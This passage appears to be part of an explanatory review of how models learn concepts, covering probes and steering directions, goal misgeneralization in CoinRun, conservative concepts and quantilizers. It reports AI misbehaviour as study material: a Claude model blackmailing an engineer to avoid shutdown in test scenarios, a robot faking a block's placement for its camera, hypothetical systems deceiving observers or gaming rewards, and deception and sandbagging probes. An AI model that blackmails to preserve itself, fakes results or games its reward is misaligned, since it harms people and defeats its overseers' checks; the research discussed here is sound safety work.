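In other studies, the difference of means mostly ties with logistic regression or loses to it. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of the language model Gemma-2, with 144 training examples per concept. The test data included hard cases in which a related word appeared with a different meaning. The average AUROC was 0.942 for the difference of means and 0.940 for logistic regression. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that a mean direction built from fifty examples came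 within 2.1 percentage points of logistic regression trained on the same number of examples. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared several alternatives to logistic regression for detecting lies, including the difference of means. The clearest gain was slight and came from a method that separates truth from whether a sentence is affirmative or negated.

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones on Twitter and on Reddit. On Twitter, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9, and the difference of means reached about 0.8. On Reddit the gap was small. When they tested each probe on data from the other site, all the methods scored around 0.7 to 0.8.

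Despite this moderate transfer, the two directions captured different kinds of rhetorical question. The difference of means from Reddit gave its highest scores to questions that organize a long argument. The one from Twitter gave higher scores to short, abrupt questions, and its second-highest score on the Reddit data went to a post labelled as a genuine request for information. An average describes the members of a particular dataset, and typical rhetorical questions differ between Twitter and Reddit.

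When a probe fails to transfer, the activations may still contain the information it needs. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) applied deception probes to three new tests, the last of which was for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The probes had AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606, while probes trained on the new tests reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

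*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that transfer between domains depends almost entirely on how similar the two domains' directions are, provided the measure of similarity accounts for how the activations vary (R² was at least 0.95). But you need a probe for the new domain to calculate that similarity, so it is more useful for explaining a failed transfer than for predicting one.

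### Steering along a direction

Researchers also use these directions to steer a model, which means changing its behavior by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it runs. A direction that detects a concept well may work poorly for steering, as the two-channel example shows.

Adding the difference of means to the average minus member, at (−1.5, 0), gives the average plus member, at (1.5, 0). Moving from the same starting point along the filter instead reaches the same filter score as the average plus member at (−0.9, 1.2). But fewer than 1% of plus members lie as far from their average as this second point does, measured by Mahalanobis distance. Later layers of a network may not treat such an unusual activation as an example of the concept.

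In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) checked this in image networks by adding known features, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin. They found the true direction by comparing the activations with and without the timestamp. The difference of means was closer to the true direction than the filter was in every layer they tested, but the filter separated the two sets of images better.

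Marks and Tegmark shifted language models' activations to make them treat false Spanish translations as true, or true ones as false. In the results below, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model treated the statements like genuine examples of the opposite kind. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Model and training statements | Difference of means, false to true | Logistic regression, false to true | Difference of means, true to false | Logistic regression, true to false |
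|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, cities | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 13B, cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| 70B, cities | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 70B, cities and negations | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The difference of means works much better than logistic regression in the 13B model, but in the 70B model logistic regression is slightly better at making true statements look false.

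The size of the shift may explain part of the 13B result. They scaled each direction so that adding it raised the average false statement's score on that direction's own probe to the average true statement's score. This scaling makes the logistic shift shorter than the difference-of-means shift unless the two directions coincide. In the two-channel example, the logistic shift has a length of about 1.3 and the difference-of-means shift about 3.

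A strong effect also doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark built another difference-of-means direction from probable and improbable text, without truth labels. It detected truth worse than chance on some datasets, but in the 13B model it still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because true translations are also much more probable as text.

*AxBench* is a fairer comparison in one respect, because Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength separately for each method and concept. A language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and presence of the concept. The difference of means averaged 0.239 and logistic regression 0.098, although the two had tied at detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. A direction trained for both detection and steering scored 0.543, so a single direction can steer much better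 than one built from class averages.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) got a rather different result in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, such as to answer in a structured data format or in plain prose, and used probes to predict which instruction the model would follow. LDA was 97% accurate, logistic regression 92% and the difference of means 81%. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the instructions was 80% accurate, so the difference of means barely improved on it.

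They then tried to steer the model toward following the developer. Without steering, it did so 13.2% of the time on the four conflicts they used. The LDA direction raised this to only 15.6%, even though it was the best detector. Averaging four logistic regression directions, one for each conflict, raised it to 53.0%, and none of the four came close to that on its own at the same strength. They didn't steer with the plain difference of means, so this result doesn't directly test it. But LDA gives the fullest description of the three methods, because it models both the averages and the spread, and it barely helped control the model.

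*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* similarly found that directions trained on many kinds of truthfulness detected it broadly, but directions specific to one domain were better for steering. The paper suggests that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes.

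## Would a fuller concept of the goal prevent goal misgeneralization?

A direction that detects a concept inside a language model may have little effect on what the model writes. Agents trained by reward can have the opposite problem, in which something they have learned strongly controls their behaviour but isn't what their designers meant to teach. This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent often seems to have learned only the easiest sign that a reward is near, so a fuller concept of the goal sounds like an obvious remedy.

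### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent, and collecting the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates as many levels as needed.

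In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and those that lead to reward become more likely. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents learned to dodge the obstacles and reach it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

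An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it by accident fairly often, so the success rate can overstate how well the agent has learned to seek it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, reports that an agent trained this way collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. That small gap may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

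Langosco and colleagues also examined what the two parts of their agent had learned. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts future reward, which training uses to improve the actor. In a test with 950 images, the critic predicted much more reward near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. An actor that had learned to seek the wall would have stopped there, but the agent kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So neither part had learned about the coin. The critic had learned to associate reward with the end wall, while the actor had learned to run right.

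This has become a standard illustration of the problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it.

### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that other researchers had trained to learn by watching. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changes every time. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it.

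Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it and received repeated penalties. The agent had access to its own past rewards, so it had enough information to detect the problem and start exploring. But in training, following the expert had worked as well as finding the right order.

When the agent's view was turned upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing sensible. That is also a failure, but a much milder one, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent that followed the anti-expert did much worse because it was so good at following.

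### Why reward works like a boundary

In CoinRun's training levels, an agent that looks for coins and an agent that runs to the right collect the same reward, so an agent can earn it without learning what a coin looks like. It can use any feature that gets it to the coin, just as a discriminative learner can use any feature that separates the cats from the dogs.

The training signal for recognizing coins also fades once the agent does well without that skill. In this kind of training, an action becomes more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic predicted. Suppose an agent that always runs right gets the coin in 98% of levels and dies in the other 2%. Recognizing coins wouldn't prevent any of those deaths, so training would do almost nothing to teach it. This is much like gradient starvation in classifiers, where features that already fit the labels leave little gradient for learning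 others.

Some proxies are also easier to learn because they come up more often than the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests with them, and rewarded it only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to collect another key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent put off opening the last chest to collect keys it couldn't use.

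Whether a fuller description helps depends on whether it describes the goal or the rest of the world. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. Improving the world model should make the agent less clumsy in new situations. But if the reward model is biased, a better world model can make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a CoinRun agent that perfectly understood monsters, lava and jumping would just run past the coin more reliably.

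### Whole goals or fragments?

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines which goals trained agents pursue in new situations. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, in a small maze, gaining 1 point for reaching it and losing 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on a single object each, covering three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young then trained copies of these twelve on a second object, producing 96 more agents for a total of 108.

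In each test, the maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairings of 24 objects, running each pairing 100 times. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal.

Training an agent to reach red crosses does not determine whether it should prefer a blue cross or a red ring, yet each agent's choices mostly fitted a single ranking. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairings to give every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding those where the agent was close to indifferent. This figure covers a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze.

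Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not always. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred cross-shaped objects to red ones, while the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Colour mattered far more than shape in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Which feature an agent picks up seems to depend on details that the designers may not know in advance, such as how its network represents the objects.

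Features learned in the first stage of training also persisted through the second and could interfere with learning new ones. When an agent trained on red diamonds was then trained on red crosses, its preference for red grew stronger, but its preference for crosses ended up much weaker than that of an agent trained only on red crosses.

Brown and Young built a small mathematical model of this process. In a simplified version, training adds value to the goal's features until the goal object is worth 1 in total, and all features are equally easy to learn. After training on red diamonds, "red" and "diamond" are worth 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because of its colour. Training on red crosses only has to make up the other 0.5, which it splits between the two features:

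| Feature | After training on red diamonds | After further training on red crosses | After training on red crosses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The final agent values a red cross at 1 and a red diamond at 1.25, so it still prefers the diamond, its old goal, even though the last stage of training rewarded only red crosses. The effect of the order of the stages may be small, though, because a version of the model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices across the whole dataset almost as well as the full version.

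Brown and Young fitted the agents' choices in two ways that help show whether agents learn whole goals or fragments of them, such as a colour or a shape. In the first, every object had its own score for each agent. In the second, every colour and shape had a score, and an object's score was the sum of the two. Their measure of error was 0.368 for random guessing, 0.125 for the summed scores and 0.092 for the separate scores. Adding up scores for fragments therefore achieves about 88% of the improvement over guessing that separate scores achieve. The true share may be higher, because the method with separate scores has more numbers to adjust and can fit some of the noise.

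This doesn't quite prove that agents learn fragments, because a naive Bayes learner with a full description of red crosses would also add up the evidence from colour and shape. The unevenness is better evidence. Both features identified the goal in every training maze, but the agent trained on red diamonds gave little weight to shape, whereas an agent with a good description of red diamonds would presumably use both. The disagreement between the actor and the critic in CoinRun also suggests that agents learn fragments. Still, Brown and Young used one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent, so it is unclear how far their results extend to other systems.

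### What a full description of the goal would contain

Suppose an agent learned everything about the places where it was rewarded. In CoinRun's training levels, each of those places has a coin and an end wall. A full description would include both, but it wouldn't specify which one the designers cared about.

Consider a learner that describes rewarding places as having a coin and a wall, and other places as having neither. It also allows for a small chance that a feature doesn't match, say 1 in 1,000 for the coin and 1 in 100 for the wall. If the two kinds of place are equally common, the odds that a coin without a wall is rewarding are

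(0.999 / 0.001) × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 10 to 1 in favour

If we swap the two small chances, the odds become 10 to 1 against. We can't tell from the training levels which version is right, because the coin and the wall always appeared together in them. In both versions, though, only about 0.5% of places have a coin without a wall, so a density check would flag such a case. So the learner can detect that the case is unusual, but its answer depends on an arbitrary assumption.

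The same thing happens in LDA, which did so well against a shortcut in the artificial data of Li and colleagues. Its weight on the shortcut there was (2r − 1) / (2r(1 − r)B), where r is how often the shortcut is right and B is its size. As r approaches 1, the top of this fraction approaches 1 and the bottom approaches 0, so the weight grows without limit. The core feature's weight stays at 88.9 throughout. With B = 1, the less noisy core feature and unlimited data, we get:

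| How often the shortcut is right in training | LDA's weight on the shortcut | LDA's accuracy when the shortcut is wrong | Logistic regression's weight on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.4 | about 100% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 49.5 | 99.8% | 4.6 |
| 99.5% | 99.5 | 21% | 5.3 |
| 99.9% | 499.5 | 0% | 6.9 |

LDA goes from nearly perfect to nearly always wrong as the shortcut's reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%, although the core feature alone would still give the right answer almost every time. This happens because LDA gives more weight to features that vary less within a category, and a shortcut that is almost always right hardly varies. Logistic regression's weight on the shortcut also grows without limit, but so slowly that it still gets nearly all of these examples right in the bottom row. So in this case, LDA, which describes the categories, gives much worse labels than logistic regression,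 which only separates them.

LDA's description of the categories would still show that something is wrong. In the bottom row, a typical plus example whose shortcut points to minus lies about 32 standard deviations from the centre of the plus category and about 13 from the centre of the minus category, according to LDA's bell curves. LDA confidently labels it minus because 13 is less than 32, but a density check would reject both labels. The same thing happens at x = 10 on the number line.

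Features that vary smoothly can cause a similar problem if they are strongly correlated within each category, because LDA's weights then become unstable. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 within each category, and the coin-like feature's average differs by 2 between the categories. If the wall-like feature's average differs by 1.9, the weights are about 6 for the coin and −4 for the wall, but if it differs by 2.1, they are about −4 for the coin and 6 for the wall. A small sampling error could make the learner count the coin as evidence against a reward. Ignoring correlations avoids this instability, but *A Direct Estimation Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2011) shows that it generally makes a classifier less efficient.

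A density check would be harder in a real game than in these examples. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels, and the densities that models assign to photographs depend mostly on other things. The check would need features that already represent "coin" and "wall" separately.

A conservative concept of the goal would require the whole description, so the agent would go only to places with both a coin and a wall. This would rule out an empty end wall, but it would also rule out a coin anywhere else, and the agent would never collect the moved coin.

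### No amount of capability settles the question

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both goals in every training situation. Their lemma applies to training methods that might produce any agent that performs optimally in those situations. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal that differs badly from it in new situations, such a method may produce an agent that pursues the other goal there.

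One of their examples is an AI system that predicts whether computer code is correct. A human engineer supplies the labels, and every label in training is right. The system might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies get a perfect score in training, but they give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where people would most like the system's help.

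A fuller description doesn't help much here either. The examples labelled "correct" are all correct, and the engineer approved all of them, so a full description of what they share would include both facts, just as it would include both the coin and the wall in the earlier case.

The lemma shows that the wrong agent is possible, but not how likely it is. It also doesn't apply to a method that reliably selects the right agent from those that do equally well in training. A preference for full descriptions might qualify if it happened to favour the intended goal, but the LDA calculation shows that it can just as easily favour the shortcut. Friedl and colleagues also limit their impossibility result to training that depends only on behaviour. They suggest that researchers could add feedback from interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a system.

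The situation is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict. Every optimal system then provably predicts the engineer's opinion, because reporting the truth would reduce its reward.

### Finding out which goal is meant

The remedies that look promising all add information missing from the original training data. The simplest is more varied training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often.

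Someone has to know which variation to add, and a description could help. In active learning, a system chooses which examples to have labeled, usually the ones it is least sure about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails when the system has learned a shortcut, because it is confident and wrong on the examples where the shortcut and the core feature conflict. The LDA example above has this problem, since its posterior is nearly certain. A check on the density would pick out that example for a person to label.

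Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a more systematic approach called concept extrapolation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a system that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Its reward depends on the text, so if it later gains the ability to change the text, it can write "happy" on a picture of a miserable person and collect the reward.

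Armstrong's solution is for the system to detect when the face and the text no longer match. It should then generate several candidates for what the reward might have been for, such as "smiling faces" and "the word happy", instead of continuing with whichever one it learned first.

The system needs some way to determine which candidate features to consider. Armstrong's example uses pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. Both digits are 0 in one category and 1 in the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top 0 would also be enough to sort the pictures, as would hundreds of other details. If the system sees unlabelled pictures with a 0 above a 1, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ. If it sees pictures in which the left and right halves of a digit don't match, different features become relevant.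 The system can learn from unlabelled data which features can vary separately, but not which one the designers meant.

Armstrong admits that no theory guarantees success. In some cases, such as a car painted a new colour, there is only one sensible way to extend the concept. In others, there may be too many possible ways to extend it, and a wrong choice may do too much harm.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) turns a similar idea into a training method for classifiers. The method first learns several classifiers that all fit the labelled data but disagree about unlabelled data from the new setting, then uses a few labels from that setting to choose among them. The equivalent in CoinRun would be to learn both "coin" and "end wall" as possible goals, then ask for the correct goal in a level where the two are in different places. One correct answer would decide between them. With 16 candidates,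 four answers could be enough if each ruled out half of those remaining. The paper reports much better performance than earlier methods on data this ambiguous.

Neither method needs a full model of the category. Comparing different boundaries can reveal the ambiguity where they classify the same case differently, and the few extra labels then resolve it.

### Searching for the levels that tell goals apart

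Agents are harder to fix with a few labels because someone has to find or build situations in which the possible goals lead to different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, let an adversary choose the training levels. For each level, they define the agent's regret as

regret = best achievable return − the agent's return

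where the return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them until it does well there too.

Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 of every 1,000 training levels. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.1% of the possible average return, so ordinary training may well not correct this behavior. But in the remaining level its regret is high, meaning that its return is far below the best possible. An adversary that finds such levels can present only those until the mouse learns to look for the cheese.

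They prove that if the levels that distinguish the goals are rare enough, an agent that ignores the true goal can still be within any given margin of the best average return. But they also prove that an agent within the same margin of the lowest possible worst-case regret must be within that margin of the best return on any mix of the available levels. The second result assumes an adversary that always finds the worst mix.

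Real adversaries aren't perfect, so the researchers tested several in three simple games. The cheese was usually in the corner in one game and usually on a dish in another, and the third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% of the levels to separate the goals in the corner and keys-and-chests games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the levels separated the goals. The best adversary, which could edit levels and knew the exact regret, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

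Knowing the exact regret is a big advantage, but calculating it requires knowing the best possible return in every level. Without this knowledge, the adversary estimated regret by comparing the agent's current return with its highest past return in that level. This estimate failed in the keys and chests task because chests were scarce in the levels that mattered, so the agent had rarely done well in them and its estimated regret was small. In that task, training with the adversary that could edit levels did worse than ordinary training.

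If none of the training levels separates the goals, an adversary that can only choose among them can't help. It has to be able to create such levels by editing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is right in the unusual levels. This is easy to ensure for cheese, because the program has the cheese's location. It is much harder for the code checker, because an adversary might find a program with a bug so subtle that the engineer would label the program correct, which would make the reward wrong.

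### Teaching the reasons

Designers of language models can also state in words which features of a case matter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic that come close to this. The researchers tested Claude, the company's language model, in fictional scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

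Training the model first on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses in the training data also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset worked equally well, although its scenarios were quite different. In them, the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma.

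In another experiment, researchers trained a model on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Training directly on scenarios like those in the test could also lower the measured rate, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

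This result supports full descriptions over boundaries only by analogy. A list of correct choices leaves open why they were correct, and an explanation narrows down the possible reasons, much as "it's the coin we want" would in CoinRun. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare a generative learner with a discriminative one, and the quality of the responses mattered a great deal. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full procedure. The model had also learned the concepts of blackmail and honesty in earlier training, so an explanation could refer to them. A CoinRun agent that has never learned to recognize a coin couldn't use an explanation that mentions one.

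## Does a full description stay safe when a system searches for the best instance?

An agent that has learned the intended goal still has to search for ways to achieve it, and searching requires a much more accurate concept than sorting does. A classifier that wrongly accepts one object in a billion would be excellent for sorting objects as they turn up. But if a system uses it to choose among a trillion possible designs, about 1,000 bad ones will pass. If any of those is cheaper or easier to make than a design that truly qualifies, the search is likely to select it. Nguyen and colleagues used this kind of search to produce their fooling images.

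### Smiling faces, burritos and screwdrivers

One response is to make the concept narrower. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, starts from an early proposal to train an AI system on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. The simplest concept that fits the examples might cover anything shaped like a smile. A powerful system could then turn all the matter it can reach into molecule-sized smiley faces, because it can make far more of those than smiling people.

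A conservative concept is the simple but narrow kind that the size principle also favours. It might instead require a smile on the face of a real human who is experiencing pleasure. Arbital also describes conservative planning, in which the system sticks to ordinary means, such as an existing drug like heroin instead of a newly invented one. As that example shows, a conservative plan can still be terrible. Arbital presents conservatism as one safety measure among several.

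The article's other example is a request for a burrito that is safe to eat. The designers show the system five good burritos and five other things. If none of the other things is a poisoned burrito, the simplest boundary between the two groups need not exclude poison. The designers could add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might still allow ricin and, if they ruled that out, radioactive iodine. A conservative concept is supposed to exclude poisons the designers never thought of, because the five good burritos contain none.

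Readers asked in the comments on the article whether a full description is just a classifier heavily penalized for false positives. The number line shows that it isn't. With the categories centred at −1 and 1, suppose that wrongly accepting a minus counts as 100 times worse than wrongly rejecting a plus. The classifier should then accept only inputs with odds of at least 100 to 1 in favour of plus, which moves the boundary from 0 to 2.3. It now rejects about 90% of genuine plus members, yet it still accepts x = 10, x = 1,000 and everything beyond. The penalty makes the classifier stricter near the other category but has no effect on the open side, where a search will go.

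Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate the same problem with screwdrivers in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). They imagine giving a system detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. If its concept of a screwdriver is too simple, it may make an extremely tiny one because that is cheaper. If its concept is too narrow, it may accept only the original 10,000, none of which it can copy exactly. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a search often pushes the others to extremes, and people may care about one of those.

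They go through the obvious methods and find a problem with each:

- A plain classifier learns from negative examples that don't include the strange objects a search would reach. Researchers can add some, but people may find strange objects hard to label, and the networks of the time still had further errors after such training.
- Generative adversarial training uses one network to make objects and another to tell them from real ones. The second may notice differences that the first can't remove, such as the exact shade of paint on the handle.
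- An autoencoder compresses each object into a few important features, and a generator could then make new objects that match on those. But the autoencoder can make mistakes too, and a search might find a weird object that it wrongly treats as a match.

Full descriptions include features that don't matter. A complete description of the 10,000 screwdrivers includes their paint, but the new screwdriver doesn't need to match it. Something other than a more detailed description has to determine which features matter, as the coin and wall examples showed.

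Taylor and colleagues also suggest defining the conservative concept as the set of things that are unambiguously positive. For example, the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 could be examples of odd numbers, odd numbers from 3 to 19, or primes up to 19. A cautious system would choose 7, which belongs to all three sets, over 21, which belongs only to the odd numbers. This approach depends more on having several competing concepts than on having a detailed one. Taylor and colleagues say it isn't yet clear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether such concepts form a natural category.

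### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that conservative concepts might need no special work. Christiano (2016) separates two situations. In the first, people hope the system will extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as they intended, and Christiano felt hopeless about that. In the second, "burrito" means whatever some judge would accept, where the judge is a process that people can run. The only worry then is that the system will make mistakes.

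Suppose the concept of "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn in the second situation. A system that learned this concept could use it to make definite burritos and collect a high reward. The system should therefore learn it through ordinary training, without anyone building in a preference for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the screwdriver proposal, replied that generalizing cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler than defining an ideal judge. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a judge that nobody could tamper with and that would recognize poisons unknown to its builders.

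Christiano answered that the problem looks manageable if the judge needs to be only modestly more capable than the burrito maker. The judge could check a random 1% of the burritos and spend 50 times as much computation on each as the maker did, which would increase the total computation by only half. It could also examine the steps of a plan before the maker carries them out. But the maker might still come up with a trick that the judge doesn't, which Christiano called the biggest open problem for the approach.

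The agents in CoinRun could have learned a concept of the coin but didn't need to, which suggests another gap in the argument. A system will learn to avoid poisoned burritos only if it sometimes proposes one in training and the judge catches it. Random checks can correct a mistake that the system makes thousands of times, but they help much less with one that happens once and does irreversible harm.

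### What should the search aim for?

A learned concept can serve as a target in several ways, and on the number line they give very different results:

| Rule for producing a "plus" | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximize the posterior p(plus\|x) | x grows without limit |
| Maximize the density p(x\|plus) | x = 1 exactly |
| Draw a sample from p(x\|plus) | x varies, and is between 0 and 2 about two thirds of the time |

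Maximizing the density seems conservative when members vary in only a few ways, because it picks an ordinary member. This fits Arbital's idea of trying to stay in the centre of what people have already approved. When members can vary in many ways, the point of highest density is no longer an ordinary member.

Suppose each member has 1,000 independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nearly all members lie in a thin shell about √1,000, or 31.6, from the centre, as with the typical set described earlier. The centre is the densest point, with about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a typical member, but it is unlike any example the learner has seen. The region within 20 of the centre has so little volume that it contains fewer than one member in 10⁶⁸.

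An object that is exactly average in 1,000 ways is atypical, but it could still be a good screwdriver, so being atypical doesn't make it dangerous. The examples provide no direct evidence that such an object is safe, though. A search for the photograph with the highest density would probably give a useless result, and might well end with a blank square, because Nalisnick and colleagues' model gave its highest densities to images of a single flat colour.

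The densest point also depends on which quantity we measure. For the pipes in Le Lan and Dinh's argument, maximizing density selects the widest pipe if we measure radius, but the narrowest possible pipe if we measure flow. Changing the quantity doesn't affect which pipes we draw in a random sample.

Sampling also avoids the strange centre, because samples from a correct model look like real members. Some will look like members of the other category. On the number line, 16% of plus samples fall below 0, where a classifier would label them minus. The bigger drawback is that sampling doesn't select for quality, so finding a better screwdriver than the usual one requires some search.

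### Good fakes and ordinary dangers

A description can be correct and still describe the wrong thing. A poisoned burrito can look the same on camera as a safe one, so the proposal on Arbital is for the concept to cover the causes of the sensor data instead of the data itself. The robotics researcher Chelsea Finn reportedly described a robot that had learned to recognize when a block was in a slot. The robot placed the block so that it appeared on camera to be in the slot when it was actually far away. A more detailed description of the images would not have solved this, because the robot could have met it with a more convincing illusion.

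Taylor and colleagues discuss how a system might learn about causes. Suppose people want a sandwich in the room. The system could supply one, or it could put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and trick the human observer. The two situations give the same readings now but would give different ones if the camera moved. A system that represents situations by what it could observe next should therefore tell them apart. This approach fails if the system replaces its sensors' input with a convincing virtual world, because no later observation would reveal the difference. Taylor and colleagues suggest looking at the steps that led to that situation, though they say the idea needs more work.

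Ordinary examples can also be dangerous. If one normal burrito in 10,000 carries a harmful germ, a system that imitates normal burritos perfectly will make about 100 harmful ones in every million. And a concept of one good burrito doesn't limit how many the system makes. For example, a plan to fill the world with real smiling people would pass a test that checks one person at a time.

Conservatism can also rule out the things people most want, such as a new drug that cures a disease but is unlike every existing drug. Arbital's answer is to let the system propose an unusual step, such as building a burrito with nanomachines, but flag it for a person to approve. This is a sensible use of a density check, but it relies on people being able to judge those steps.

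Errors in the density model are another problem. Arbital warns that if designers rely on conservatism against a very powerful search, the search may find loopholes in the definition of "conservative" too. Fetaya and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect model can be confidently wrong at high-density points, which a cutoff on density doesn't remove.

Tests of adversarial robustness are usually milder than a search for the best instance, because the attacker starts with a real photograph and may change it only slightly. The search doesn't have to stay near a real photograph, so a diffusion classifier that resisted those attacks might still fail under it.

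### Limiting the search

Designers can limit how hard the system searches instead of perfecting the concept. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from, say, the top 1% instead of taking the best.

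This guarantees a limit on expected harm even if the score is wrong. Picking from the top 1% makes any particular action at most 100 times as likely as it was under the reference distribution, so the expected amount of any harm measured as zero or more is also at most 100 times as high. If imitating a human leads to disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer leads to disaster at most one time in 10,000.

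*When to use quantilization* explains why nobody can do better under such a cap, using a result from Taylor's paper. If no action may become more than 100 times as likely as before, the highest expected score comes from raising the best actions to that limit and dropping all the others. <br>

On the number line, a quantilizer that starts from plus members and ranks them by the posterior picks values above 3.3, with an average of 3.7. These members are unusual but real. A quantilizer therefore benefits from a full description, because the density model limits the damage from a flawed score.

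A suitable reference distribution is hard to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a random action from it must be safe, and a random action from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task. If only one human action in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% will find the cure about once in 10,000 tries. It could use the top millionth instead, but then the guarantee allows up to a million times the reference distribution's expected harm.

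Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose a disaster requires two unusual steps, and a human would take each of them 1% of the time. Humans would cause the disaster once in 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% separately at each step could cause it every time, if those steps scored highest.

Researchers who train language and image models more often use a penalty for departing from a reference distribution, usually the model as it was before this training. The training maximizes

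average score − β × KL(trained model‖reference)

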